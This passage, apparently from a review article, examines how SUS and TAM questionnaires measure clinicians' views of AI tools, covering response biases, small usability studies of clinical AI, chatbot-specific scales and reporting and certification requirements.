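all-positive SUS: 2.5 × 10d = 25d

TAM scale converted to 0 to 100: (100/6) × d, or about 17d

If respondents shifted their answers toward agreement by an average of 0.2 steps per item, an all-positive SUS score would rise by 5 points and a TAM score, converted to a 0–100 scale, by about 3. A standard SUS score would not change, because the shifts on its five positive and five negative items would cancel out.

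Mixed wording does not cancel leniency, the habit of rating products kindly, because a lenient person agrees with the favourable statements and disagrees with the unfavourable ones. Lewis cites a 2017 study by Kortum and Oswald in which SUS scores correlated with two personality traits, agreeableness and openness to experience. Acquiescence alone could not produce that result on the standard SUS, so leniency is a more likely explanation. A doctor who wanted to please the colleague who built an AI scribe could raise its score by answering as a lenient person does.

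Mixed wording can also cause errors. Respondents can miss the change of tone and agree with an unfavourable statement by accident, and researchers can forget to reverse the unfavourable items when they calculate the score. In *When designing usability questionnaires, does it hurt to be positive?*, Sauro and Lewis (2011) tested whether the protection outweighs the risk of these errors. They rewrote the five unfavourable items and compared the two versions in experiments with 161 and 213 people, covering eleven websites. The table summarises the changes.

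| Item | Standard version | All-positive version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Needlessly complex | Simple |
| 4 | Would need technical support | Could use it without technical support |
| 6 | Too much inconsistency | A lot of consistency |
| 8 | Very cumbersome | Very intuitive |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot before getting going | Could use it without learning anything new |

The statements in the all-positive version are not exact opposites of the standard ones. A doctor who had to learn one small thing about a scribe would disagree with both versions of item 10, which would raise the standard score and lower the all-positive one.

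In the second experiment, people in the United States attempted two tasks on one of seven car or finance websites, such as estimating the trade-in value of a used car. They then completed either the standard or the all-positive version, assigned at random. The standard version averaged 52.2 and the all-positive version 49.3, although acquiescence should have made the all-positive average higher. According to MeasuringU's summary, the average number of agreeing answers per questionnaire was almost the same, at 1.64 for the standard version and 1.66 for the all-positive version.

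The difference of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance. The test statistic Lewis reports implies a margin of error of about ±6.7 points, so acquiescence could still have raised the all-positive scores by up to 4 points, or about 0.15 steps per answer. Kortum, Acemyan and Oswald later repeated the comparison with 268 people in one study and 698 in another, and also found similar scores. Strong acquiescence therefore seems unlikely when people rate ordinary products, where they have little reason to please anyone.

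Making the SUS statements more extreme changes the scores. Lewis describes an experiment in which 62 volunteers at a usability conference rated the organiser's website with either the standard SUS or one of four versions that used extreme statements, such as one about needing a permanent hotline to the help desk. Few people agree with extreme statements, whether positive or negative, so the website scored lower on the version with only extreme praise than on the standard SUS, and higher on the version with only extreme criticism. Researchers who adapt the SUS to an AI tool can safely replace "system" with the tool's name, but if they make the statements much stronger, the published norms no longer apply.

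### Mistakes by respondents and researchers

Sauro and Lewis found respondent mistakes in 21 of 158 questionnaires (13 per cent). They also found that in 3 of 27 datasets (11 per cent), each a collection of questionnaires, researchers had failed to reverse the unfavourable items. With only 27 datasets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this miscoding runs from 3 to 28 per cent. Some later papers wrongly give that interval as the share of SUS scores that researchers miscalculate, but it refers to the share of datasets containing the error.

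Lewis's review gives the rate of respondent mistakes as about 17 per cent instead of 13. The higher figure probably covers only the second experiment, in which 107 people completed the standard version. Seventeen per cent of 107 is about 18 forms, which would leave 3 forms with mistakes among the other 51, or 6 per cent. If so, both figures are correct, but the error rate varied considerably between samples.

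The doctor whose ten answers gave an AI scribe a score of 70 ticked 2 for item 8, disagreeing that the scribe was cumbersome. If the doctor had misread the statement and ticked 4, the item would have contributed 1 point instead of 3, and the score would have been 65. If the researcher had instead forgotten to reverse the five unfavourable items, those items would have contributed 6 points instead of 14, and the score would have been 50. The score would also have been 50 if the doctor had misread all five items and given the mirror image of each intended answer.

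Respondent mistakes are more common in these counts, but miscoding distorts the results more. If 13 per cent of respondents made the single slip on item 8, the average would fall by only 0.65 points. Miscoding changes every score in the study and pulls it towards the middle of the scale. When a respondent's answers to the positively and negatively worded items are equally favourable to the tool, the miscoded score is always 50, whether the correct score is 90 or 10. An excellent AI scribe would then appear about as usable as the average EHR, and researchers might not check a score of 50 because it is plausible.

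Readers can detect miscoding if a publication gives the average answer to each item, because applying the scoring rule to those averages should reproduce the average score.

Respondent mistakes are harder to identify. In a supervised test, the researcher can review the form with the respondent, and some participants have told MeasuringU's staff that they forgot to reverse their ratings for the negative statements. In an online survey, researchers can only look for answers that seem contradictory, and some of those are sincere. A doctor might find a scribe very easy to use but also too inconsistent, because the quality of its drafts varies from day to day. Discarding that response as a mistake would remove a useful criticism of the AI.

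Sauro and Lewis conclude that the drawbacks of mixed wording outweigh its benefits. They say researchers who already use the standard SUS don't need to change, provided they check the scoring, and they recommend the all-positive version to those starting afresh. For clinical AI, the standard version allows closer comparison with earlier scores. The all-positive version may suit a large unsupervised survey, where nobody can correct mistakes.

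### Tone and the learnability subscale

Mixed wording also affects how the SUS items group together. In 2009, Lewis and Sauro reported that items 4 and 10, on needing technical support and having to learn a lot, grouped separately from the other eight. They proposed a "learnability" score based on those two items and a "usability" score based on the rest. This appealed to researchers because it gave them two results from one short questionnaire, and the paper had more than 350 citations by 2016.

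Later studies also found two groups of items, but items 4 and 10 never formed a group by themselves. Lewis and Sauro (2017), in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, therefore tested three possible structures on their collection of 9,156 questionnaires. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations among the items. The table gives two measures of fit. The comparative fit index should be at least 0.90, and the approximation error should be below 0.08.

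| Proposed structure | Comparative fit index | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items in one group | 0.799 | 0.190 |
| Learnability (items 4 and 10) and usability (the rest) | 0.838 | 0.173 |
| Favourable items and unfavourable items | 0.958 | 0.088 |

Grouping the items by tone fitted best, although its approximation error slightly exceeded the usual limit. People who disagreed with one unfavourable statement tended to disagree with the others, more than their general opinion of the product would predict. Lewis and Sauro consider this pattern a nuisance of no practical interest and advise researchers to report one overall score. They no longer recommend the learnability subscale for routine use. They left open that it might work in particular settings, because its items, 4 and 10, were the most closely tied to the unfavourable group.

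The learnability subscale is also vulnerable to acquiescence, because both its items (4 and 10) are unfavourable and nothing offsets a tendency to agree with them. If respondents shift one step towards agreement on every item, the learnability score falls by 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while the usability score, with five favourable and three unfavourable items, rises by 6.25. A shift of just 0.2 steps would create a gap of about 6 points between the two. An evaluation could then report that an AI tool was usable but hard to learn when its users merely tended to agree.

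Davis kept only favourably worded items in the TAM questionnaire. This avoided the problem of items grouping by positive or negative tone, but it left the questionnaire without a built-in check for careless answers or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

### Language and translation

Some people don't understand every word of the SUS. Finstad (2006), in *The System Usability Scale and Non-Native English Speakers*, describes a study of 18 native and 18 non-native English speakers, all Intel employees, who read the items aloud over the telephone and answered each one. Nine of the non-native speakers asked for help with "cumbersome" in item 8, and none of the native speakers did. More people may have misunderstood the word, because the interviewers recorded only those who asked.

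Everyone who asked what "cumbersome" meant understood "awkward", and many researchers now use that word instead. In an online survey without an interviewer, people who don't know "cumbersome" may guess or tick the middle box. If they would otherwise have ticked 2, ticking the middle box lowers the score they give the system by 2.5 points. The effect on an average score is small, but it could distort a comparison between hospitals if one employed many more non-native English speakers.

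Finstad also noticed a problem with the word "very" in items 7, 8 and 9. One participant felt confident using a system but hesitated to agree with item 9, because any agreement would have classed him as "very confident". For the same reason, a doctor who is reasonably confident using an AI scribe might tick the middle box or even disagree.

Translation avoids the problem of unfamiliar English words but may change how strongly answers to the items correlate. The translations in Lewis's review had a lower reliability (coefficient alpha of about 0.81) than the English version (about 0.91). By the formula for alpha, these values correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.30 and 0.50. Poor translation is one possible reason for the difference, but the studies also covered different products and people, and correlations tend to be lower when respondents have similar opinions.

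A reliable translation can still give higher or lower scores than the original. In one of the few direct checks, 182 people rated Gmail at 81.7 on the Slovenian SUS, close to the 83.5 that 605 people gave it in English. In two Italian surveys, however, average scores on the SUS and the four-item UMUX differed by 12.5 and 13.8 points, compared with less than 3 points in six English-language surveys. The larger gaps could come from the translation of either questionnaire or from the respondents, but they are a reason for caution when comparing an Italian hospital's SUS score with English norms.

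### Question order and the halo effect

A halo effect occurs when one impression, such as a good opinion of a company, influences judgements of something else. *Order Effects in Usability Questionnaires* (Linek, 2017) tested for a halo effect among 96 users of a German economics library. They completed a separate SUS for the library's homepage and for whichever of its three online services they knew. Half rated the homepage first and half rated it last.

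The order made a large difference for one service, a portal for publishing papers that looked unlike the rest of the library's website. It averaged 83.00 (an A on the curved scale) among people who had rated the homepage first and 68.67 (a C) among those who had not. Linek suggests that rating the homepage reminded people of the library, which had a good reputation, and that some of this goodwill carried over to the portal. The other two services were obviously connected with the library, and their scores did not differ significantly with the order.

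Only 15 people in each group knew the portal, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 22 points. The explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because Linek did not measure what people thought of the library. If the explanation is correct, question order could also matter for AI tools that run inside other software. Nurses who rate their EHR just before rating a sepsis alert might carry their frustration with the EHR into the second rating. Researchers could check for this by varying the order.

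Item order within the TAM questionnaire seems to matter less. The original form lists the six usefulness items together and then the six ease-of-use items. Critics argued that people might remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the scales look more reliable than they are. Davis and Venkatesh (1996), in *A critical assessment of potential measurement biases in the technology acceptance model*, compared grouped and mixed items in three experiments with 708 people and two systems. The order had no significant effect on reliability, validity or the estimated links between beliefs and intention. People found the mixed order more confusing and annoying, so Davis and Venkatesh recommend the grouped one. Their result doesn't rule out common method variance, because in both layouts the same person gives all the answers in the same way, which can itself make the answers correlate.

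### The direction of the answer scale

The original TAM questionnaire puts "extremely likely" on the left, while the SUS puts "strongly agree" on the right. *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* reports an experiment with 546 IBM employees who rated IBM Notes. Each employee received one of four versions of the TAM items, in which agreement increased to the left or to the right and the labels were words or numbers. Average scores for the four versions differed by at most 1.73 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the items grouped into usefulness and ease of use in every version.

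Error rates differed much more. Of the 22 people whom the researchers removed because their scores on the TAM, SUS and UMUX were more than 50 points apart, 21 had received a version of the TAM in which agreement increased from right to left, as in Davis's original. The error rate was 7.3 per cent for these versions and 0.4 per cent for the left-to-right versions. The SUS and UMUX ran from left to right, so people who received a right-to-left TAM had to switch direction partway through the survey. Their error rate might be lower in a survey that used only the TAM.

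However, requiring a gap of 50 points misses many errors. If a person's opinion corresponds to a score of 70 on both questionnaires, reading one of them backwards produces a 30, and the 40-point gap goes unnoticed. This test detects a complete reversal only if the correct score is above 75 or below 25. The researchers also excluded the people whom the format had affected most before comparing the averages and finding that scores barely moved. If all those people's errors had gone in the same direction, including them would have shifted the average for the right-to-left versions by at least 3.6 points.

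A smaller effect comes from respondents' preference for options on the left. Sauro, in *Survey Respondents Prefer the Left Side of a Rating Scale*, puts the typical difference at 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This bias should cancel out on the standard SUS, as acquiescence does, because "disagree" is on the left for both favourable and unfavourable items. It would not cancel out in the original TAM layout and could inflate scores, although the IBM experiment found no significant effect of direction on the averages. Evaluators who give clinicians both questionnaires can avoid most of these problems by running every scale from left to right.

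### Evidence from clinicians

The experiments on mixed wording, vocabulary, question order and scale direction mostly involved website users, library customers and employees of technology companies. None was designed to study clinicians, so the size of these biases among them is unknown. Doctors and nurses may make fewer mistakes because they fill in forms regularly, or more because they answer between patients.

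*Construct validity, reliability and measurement invariance of the intervention usability scale* examines how the items group together in a Finnish questionnaire adapted from the SUS, which health professionals used to rate two psychological treatments. Neither a single group of items nor the two-group structures from earlier studies fitted the answers. Three groups fitted best for one of the treatments, guided self-help, but they overlapped heavily. Rating therapy instead of software may explain part of the difference from earlier studies, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI tools.

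*Virtual Reality Human–Human Interface to Deliver Psychotherapy* gives SUS results by profession for a system designed to help people who hear voices. The relationships between the items differed among psychotherapists, nursing staff and administrators. For example, expecting most people to learn the system quickly was strongly linked to nurses' overall opinion (a loading of 0.81, where 1 is the strongest possible link) but only weakly to psychotherapists' (0.34). A single average for all staff would combine answers that may mean different things in each group.

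The item averages imply SUS scores of about 86 for the psychotherapists and 79 for the nurses. Roughly 5 points of that 7-point gap come from the unfavourable items. Nurses' answers to item 8, on whether the system was cumbersome, were about twice as spread out as the psychotherapists'. This pattern could arise because a few nurses missed the switch to unfavourable wording or because a few found the system cumbersome.

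## Usability tests of clinical AI tools with the SUS

Most evaluations of AI tools for clinicians are small. *Evaluating Human factors Design in Clinician-Facing AI Applications* (Frank, Stevens and Engineer, 2026) reviewed 85 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found a median of 17 participants. Usability or user experience was the most common main outcome, in 33 studies, ahead of trust and adoption. Only eight studies evaluated a large language model, the technology behind AI scribes and chatbots, so most of this evidence concerns older kinds of AI. One person did all the screening, so the counts may be slightly off.

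### How a typical test works

In a typical test, a few clinicians try a prototype on invented cases, comment as they go and then fill in the SUS. In *CardioAI*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a dashboard this way. It is for doctors whose patients may develop heart damage from cancer treatment. The dashboard combines readings from a wearable device with symptoms that patients report to a voice assistant. An AI model estimates each patient's risk, and the dashboard lists the factors that contributed most. Eleven clinicians helped design it, and four of them, two cancer specialists and two heart specialists, later tested the prototype.

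Wu and colleagues had each doctor explore the dashboard without guidance while thinking aloud, describing what they were looking at, what they were doing and why. They then interviewed each doctor and handed out the SUS and a workload questionnaire. Other researchers set specific tasks instead, and some record whether people complete them.

Think-aloud testing works well with few participants. A badly placed button will probably confuse several of them, and designers can learn from their comments what to change. The SUS adds a score that designers can compare with the scores of other products, but a handful of participants is too few to estimate it precisely.

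The four doctors gave CardioAI an average score of 72.33, with a standard deviation of 1.89. Standard SUS scoring cannot produce this average, because every score is a multiple of 2.5 and the average of four scores must therefore be a multiple of 0.625. The nearest possible averages are 71.875 and 72.5. Wu and colleagues may have altered the scale or miscalculated the average. Either way, it is unclear whether the published norms apply to the result.

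The interviews revealed more about trust than the SUS score did. The doctors felt confident using the dashboard, which item 9 of the SUS measures. However, one said he would go back to the patient's chart if nobody had validated the information. Another expected to forget to look at the dashboard sometimes, and admitted to ignoring risk scores in the EHR because there were so many. These comments concern reliance and adoption, which the SUS does not cover.

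### Scores from recent studies

Four other evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how varied the tools and raters behind SUS scores are. *TeleGlaukos* (Jesus, Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a platform that monitors people with the eye disease glaucoma between hospital visits. *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* (Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) tested software that advises doctors on preventing blood clots after a brain injury. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* (Russ, Mross and colleagues, 2025) studied a cabin in a German emergency department where an on-screen avatar interviews patients and AI drafts a report for the staff. *EHR Usability Test Report of ONLI Orthopedics v1* (Gillam Compliance and Consulting Associates, 2026) describes a test, carried out for US certification, of an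 EHR for orthopaedic practices.

The table compares them with CardioAI. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data.

| Study | Raters | What they did | SUS average (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 4 clinicians | Explored a dashboard of invented patients | 72.3 (1.9) | 69 to 75 |
| Jesus and colleagues | 18 patients, 4 ophthalmologists | Used the platform during real care | 79.4 (18.0) | 71 to 87 |
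| Rizvi and colleagues | 5 trauma clinicians | Worked through nine scenarios with invented patients | 77.5 (16) | 58 to 97 |
| Russ and colleagues | 20 patients | Answered the avatar's questions for about 11 minutes | 90.6 (7.9) | 87 to 94 |
| Gillam Compliance and Consulting Associates | 10 staff, mostly clinicians | Completed 16 set tasks | 85 | No SD in the summary |

All five averages are above 68, but they provide little evidence about clinicians' opinions of AI. The brain-injury software applies rules from a clinical guideline, and Rizvi and colleagues describe no AI in it. Only patients rated the emergency cabin, although staff would receive its reports. The orthopaedic test mostly covered routine work such as ordering drugs and registering patients. CardioAI is the only tool in the table that was scored by clinicians alone and had AI output as a central part of what they rated. Only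 four clinicians scored it.

Some evaluations use their own questionnaires instead of the SUS. One is *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, a 2025 case study of an AI search tool that Google and the software company MEDITECH built into MEDITECH's EHR. Before the tool's launch at a Wisconsin hospital, three users watched three minutes of instruction, explored it for five minutes and attempted 12 tasks. They did well enough that the researchers ended the test there.

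Four weeks after launch, 73 of the 176 people with access to the search tool returned a survey, so the opinions of most users are unknown. Of those who answered each question, 62 of 72 were satisfied with the tool, and 63 of 69 felt it was faster than the old search. Among the 19 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the launch, the number satisfied rose from 2 to 15. By three months, 163 of the 176 had opened the tool at least once. Together they had made just over 4,000 searches, or about two per person per week.

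In *Evaluating Medical Students' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation (CarePilot)*, Bindi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) also wrote their own questionnaire, with 27 items. They asked 44 medical students to examine an actor playing a patient with a headache and document the visit with CarePilot, an AI documentation tool. The students' ratings averaged 4.90 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.50 for confidence in accuracy. The paper does not report whether the notes were accurate.

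Two of the CarePilot results are hard to interpret. Overall satisfaction averaged 4.90, yet 13 of the 44 students reportedly gave neutral or dissatisfied answers. Even if those 13 had all ticked 3 and the other 31 had ticked 5, the average would have been 4.41. Students could skip questions, so the 13 may include missing answers. Ratings of a statement that the tool disturbed the visit averaged 2.60 with an SD of 1.77. This is close to the largest SD possible for that average (about 2), so most students must have chosen one extreme or the other. They may really have disagreed with one another, or some may have overlooked that this statement, unlike most of the others, was unfavourable.

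### What a few ophthalmologists can establish

TeleGlaukos illustrates how little a small group of clinicians can establish. The 22 people who rated it included only four ophthalmologists, so its average of 79.43 mostly reflects patients' opinions. The ophthalmologists' own average was 86.25, with an SD of 9.24. The usual formula for a confidence interval is:

95% interval = average ± t × SD / √n

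Here n is the number of respondents, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks, from about 2.1 for 20 people to 3.18 for four. For the ophthalmologists, the margin is 3.18 × 9.24 / 2, or 14.7 points, so the interval runs from about 72 to 101.

The formula gives an upper limit above 100, the highest possible SUS score, because it assumes that averages could vary equally far in both directions, and the ophthalmologists' average was too close to 100 for that. The data are compatible with anything from slightly above-average usability to a perfect score. A margin of error of 5 points would require just over 50 respondents if their scores varied as much as those of the whole TeleGlaukos sample.

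Small groups also weaken comparisons. The ophthalmologists scored the platform 8 points higher than the patients did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the two groups found it about equally usable, but acknowledge that there were few ophthalmologists. The result is also compatible with a large difference between the groups.

The TeleGlaukos score is not evidence about AI either. The platform includes a language model that can help patients with its questionnaires, but rules written by glaucoma specialists trigger the alerts. Jesus and colleagues state clearly that they did not analyse how often anyone used the model, whether its answers were accurate or what users thought of it. Still, someone who saw only the score and the words "AI-assisted" could easily think the score was a rating of the AI.

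### Good scores alongside serious faults

In the brain-injury study, Rizvi and colleagues compared a SUS score with a list of the software's faults. Patients with a brain injury need blood thinners to prevent clots, but a dose given too early can worsen bleeding in the brain. The software sorts patients into three risk groups and uses seven alerts to guide scans, drug orders and laboratory tests. The researchers asked five trauma clinicians to think aloud while working through nine scenarios by video call. Three evaluators, two of them physicians, separately checked the screens against a list of design principles.

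The clinicians found the tasks easy, rating them 5.9 out of 7 on average, and gave the software a SUS score of 77.5. Yet the two methods together identified 66 different problems. Eleven came from the test environment, and Rizvi and colleagues graded the other 55 by severity:

| Severity | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 11 | Fix if time allows |
| Minor | 32 | Low priority |
| Major | 10 | High priority |
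| Catastrophic | 2 | Fix before release |

Most of the 66 problems were small, and their number does not necessarily mean that the software was bad. The two catastrophic problems matter more because, by definition, the team needed to fix them before the software went into use. They could not be inferred from the SUS score of 77.5. The most common complaint, with 17 problems, was a lack of supporting evidence. Clinicians disagreed with some of the software's thresholds and wanted references to the research behind them. Such doubts could affect whether they followed the advice, but no SUS item covers evidence.

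The sessions with clinicians revealed all 12 major and catastrophic problems, while the evaluators who inspected the screens found only cosmetic and minor ones. The test was therefore valuable, even though the SUS score summarized it poorly. A hospital considering an AI tool would learn more from the developer's list of unresolved problems than from the tool's SUS score.

### Why scores from small tests may be too high

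Developers often test their own tools. The doctors who rated CardioAI had helped to design it, so they were partly judging their own suggestions. In the brain-injury study, two or three of the technical staff who had helped build the software joined each video call, and clinicians may soften their criticism in front of them. Google funded the study of the EHR search tool, and five of its six authors worked for Google or MEDITECH.

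An independent tester can reduce this pressure. In the orthopaedic test, no participant had a direct connection with the developer. The administrator told participants that he or she had not helped create the software and asked them to be honest. The score was still 85, but a single test cannot show how much difference independence makes.

Volunteers may be more enthusiastic about a tool than the people who will eventually have to use it. Russ and colleagues approached 25 patients, and five declined because they were not interested. If those five had tried the cabin and given it a score of 60, the average would have fallen from 90.6 to 84.5. Clinicians who volunteer to test an AI scribe may also be unusually keen on AI, and a hospital that makes the scribe compulsory will have to satisfy those who did not volunteer as well.

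Users may rate a new tool too highly because it is new, or too low because they haven't learned to use it. The students used CarePilot for only one visit, with technical support at hand and no other patients waiting. Such a short test would rarely reveal errors that occur in one note out of fifty. The patients in *TeleGlaukos* had used the platform for several weeks before rating it, so their scores are more informative about everyday use.

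Very high scores create a ceiling effect, in which so many people choose the best possible answers that the questionnaire can no longer distinguish between them. The middle half of the scores for the emergency cabin lay between 90.0 and 97.5. Coefficient alpha was only 0.44, which for ten items corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.07. Russ and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation, which leaves little for the items to correlate on. The low alpha means that the scores are of little use for identifying who liked the cabin more or for detecting an improvement, but it doesn't mean that the patients answered carelessly.

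The same patients also completed a questionnaire on trust in automation. They rated the cabin's reliability and competence at 3.62 out of 5, which would be about 66 on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 12 of the 20 agreed that the information they received was of high quality. The two questionnaires have different norms, so this 66 is not exactly comparable with the SUS score of 90.6. Still, the patients evidently found the cabin very easy to use but were less convinced that it was competent.

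A score of 68 is the average for earlier products, but several evaluations use it as a pass mark. Russ and colleagues describe 68 or more as good usability and report that no patient scored the cabin lower. Jesus and colleagues note that TeleGlaukos exceeded the benchmark. For a small study, it matters whether the whole confidence interval lies above 68. The brain-injury software scored 77.5, but its interval starts at 58, so its true average could be below that of earlier products.

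No study in the table measured how much these biases changed its score. A study could do this by randomly assigning clinicians to rate the same tool for either its developer or an outsider. Without such measurements, subtracting a fixed number of points to correct a developer's score would be guesswork.

### Does generative AI break the scale?

Two doctors who give a generative AI model the same request may receive different answers. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* that this violates the SUS's assumption that a system behaves fairly consistently. Without that consistency, they argue, ratings of the interface also reflect delays, variation between answers and hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). A team might then respond to a low score by redesigning the screens when the model was the problem.

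Park and colleagues base the argument on four of their own laboratory studies, two of voice assistants in cars and two of image tools for designers. In one of the car studies, follow-up interviews indicated that hallucinations, delays and unexpected answers had often influenced the SUS ratings. None of the studies involved clinicians, and Park and colleagues do not estimate by how many points a hallucination lowers a SUS score. They present their conclusions as lessons from experience, not statistical findings.

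An AI scribe's SUS score could depend on how many testers happen to notice an error. Suppose ten doctors test a scribe, and each gives it 80 if the draft is accurate but 55 if they notice an invented symptom. If three doctors notice one, the average is 72.5. If five notice one when the test is repeated, the average is 67.5, and the scribe falls from above the benchmark to below it without any change to the software.

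The main reply is that doctors never use the interface without the output. The ISO definition of usability includes the quality of the result, so an AI scribe that invents symptoms is less usable and should score lower. A hospital choosing between two scribes has little reason to care whether the interface or the model caused a low score, because it would be buying the interface and model together.

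This reply works for comparing whole products, and Park and colleagues themselves consider the SUS useful for comparison. But it doesn't help a developer work out what to fix. For that, they recommend interviews, logs that mark each delay and hallucination, and extra questions about trust and whether the output matched what the person wanted. In one study, they separated sessions with hallucinations from those without, which made the scores easier to interpret.

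The reply also depends on users noticing bad output. Delays are easier to notice than omissions, so a slow, accurate scribe could score lower than a fast one that leaves out allergies. SUS scores reflect only some effects of the AI, and the ones they miss may be more dangerous. Researchers could test whether doctors notice errors by planting some in the drafts and recording how many each doctor corrects.

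### Questionnaires for chatbots

Some researchers have written new questionnaires for conversational systems. Simone Borsci and colleagues developed the BUS-11, which has 11 items in five groups. *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users* (2026), which tests a Chinese translation, lists the items, and the table summarizes them.

| Group | What the items cover |
|---|---|
| Access | Finding the chatbot; finding its functions |
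| Quality of functions | Clear communication; keeping track of context; understandable replies |
| Conversation and information | Understanding the user's goal; right amount of information; only the information needed; accurate replies |
| Privacy | Informing the user of privacy issues |
| Response time | A short wait |

Unlike the SUS, the BUS-11 includes a question about whether the replies seemed accurate. It also separates waiting time from the quality of information, so a developer could tell whether users disliked the delay or the answers. This partly addresses the objection of Park and colleagues, although users can mark a chatbot down only for errors they notice.

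The Chinese study collected 438 ratings of ten chatbots from 214 people, just over half of whom worked in health care. Each person completed a set task, such as asking a chatbot to interpret a hepatitis B test, before filling in the questionnaire. Factor analysis of the nine items in the first three groups reproduced those groups. The study did not compare the ratings with the correctness of the replies, so it does not show that the accuracy item can detect errors. Two-thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the chatbots were general ones rather than tools for clinicians.

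The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) is closer to traditional usability questionnaires and covers ease of use, navigation, how clearly the chatbot introduces itself and how it handles errors. According to *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, the CUQ may neglect whether the information is adequate, whether the chatbot understands context, and users' concerns about privacy and trust. That study promotes a rival questionnaire, but its criticism is consistent with the topics the CUQ emphasises.

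The BUS-11 or CUQ could suit a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about drugs, but they fit other clinical AI less well. An AI scribe mostly listens to a conversation between two people, and a sepsis alert doesn't converse at all. Researchers who use either questionnaire instead of the SUS also can't compare their results with the SUS norms or with the EHR's score of 45.9. They could keep that comparison by using the SUS and adding a few questions on output quality, reported separately.

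### Reporting guidance and US certification

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI-based decision support. It has 17 AI-specific items. Researchers who follow it should report a usability evaluation, who the users were, how often they agreed with the AI, and any errors or malfunctions. A SUS score alone would satisfy only a small part of the guideline.

Published studies often fall far short of the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, applied it to six studies that had compared an AI tool with a control group. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of its 17 items. Two studies included or cited a usability evaluation, one described its users, and none reported whether errors had occurred. Without that information, readers of a disappointing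 result cannot tell whether the AI was wrong, the tool was hard to use or the doctors ignored it. The six studies covered a single condition, and the earliest dates from 2012, well before the guideline existed, so they may not be typical of newer research.

US certification has set more specific requirements for usability testing. Its "safety-enhanced design" criterion applies to EHR functions that could endanger patients if staff misused them, including decision support (Federal Register, 2024). The orthopaedic EHR report, an example of the resulting evidence, records task success, time, errors, departures from the expected sequence of steps and satisfaction. Participants explained their impressions after each task instead of thinking aloud as they worked.

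All ten participants completed all 16 tasks, and Gillam Compliance and Consulting Associates reported no major findings. Ratings of individual tasks were less uniform. Sending feedback on a decision support tool and exporting the data averaged 3 out of 5 with an SD of 2, which implies that about half the participants gave the lowest rating and half the highest. Selecting and activating a predictive tool averaged 3.5. The overall SUS score of 85 does not reflect this disagreement about the functions most relevant to AI.

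The report also gives an SD of zero seconds for 15 of the 16 task times, which is probably an error because it would mean that all ten participants took exactly the same time on each of those tasks. The choice of tasks is a more basic limitation. Participants had to switch on a predictive tool, but no task required them to recognise a wrong prediction, so a product could pass such a test even if its users followed every false alert.

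These requirements may no longer apply. ONC, the US government office responsible for health IT certification, proposed removing the safety-enhanced design criterion as soon as the final rule takes effect (*HTI 5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation*, 2026). Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* cautions that removing a criterion does not make the capability it covers unimportant. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed some certification requirements and revised others. Hospitals should therefore not assume that a newly certified EHR has been tested for usability. Those buying an AI tool can ask the developer for task results, unresolved problems and the number of clinicians who took part.

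## Surveys of clinicians' intention to use AI

Usability tests usually involve a few clinicians who have tried a tool. Surveys based on TAM or UTAUT can reach hundreds, but many respondents have never used the technology they are rating. Researchers usually measure behavioural intention as the main outcome and try to identify which beliefs correlate with it. Neither TAM nor UTAUT includes trust, but many recent surveys of clinicians add it.

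### How the surveys work

In a typical survey, each clinician fills in one online questionnaire once. It contains several statements for each concept, such as usefulness, ease of use, trust and intention, with answers on a scale of agreement. The researchers draw a diagram in which arrows run from beliefs to intention. They then use a structural equation model, a statistical method that combines the items for each concept into one score and estimates the strength of all the arrows. A simple model might contain this equation:

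intention = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use + b₃ × trust + error

The numbers b₁, b₂ and b₃ are path coefficients. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose b₁ is 0.30 and two doctors give an AI scribe the same ratings for ease of use and trust, but the first rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher. The model then predicts that the first doctor's intention to use the scribe will be 0.30 standard deviations higher.

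"Variance explained", or R², is the share of the differences in people's intentions that the equation reproduces. "Explained" is meant in a purely statistical sense. Researchers choose the direction of the arrows before the analysis, so an equation can reproduce half of the differences even if none of the beliefs causes anyone's intention.

*Technology Acceptance Models in Health Informatics* (Ammenwerth, 2019) describes a survey of 1,539 nurses who used an EHR in 15 Jordanian hospitals. Perceived usefulness explained 51 per cent of the variation in their intention to use it, and perceived ease of use explained 42 per cent. Nurses who find a system useful also tend to find it easy to use, so the two beliefs together probably explained far less than the sum of 93 per cent.

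### Health technology before AI

Richard Holden and Ben-Tzion Karsh reviewed studies of TAM in health care in 2010, before AI tools were common. As Ammenwerth reports, perceived usefulness predicted intention in all 16 data sets that tested the link. Perceived ease of use predicted it in only 7 of 13, and social influence in 4 of 8. The models explained 30 to 70 per cent of the variation in intention.

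Ease of use may still have mattered in the other six data sets, since a small study can miss a real link. According to TAM, ease of use works partly by making a system more useful, so its coefficient should shrink when usefulness is in the same equation. Holden and Karsh suggested that ease matters less to staff who are experienced with a system or have good technical support. They also thought that doctors might be too independent to be much influenced by their colleagues' opinions.

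### The 2024 meta-analysis of AI decision support

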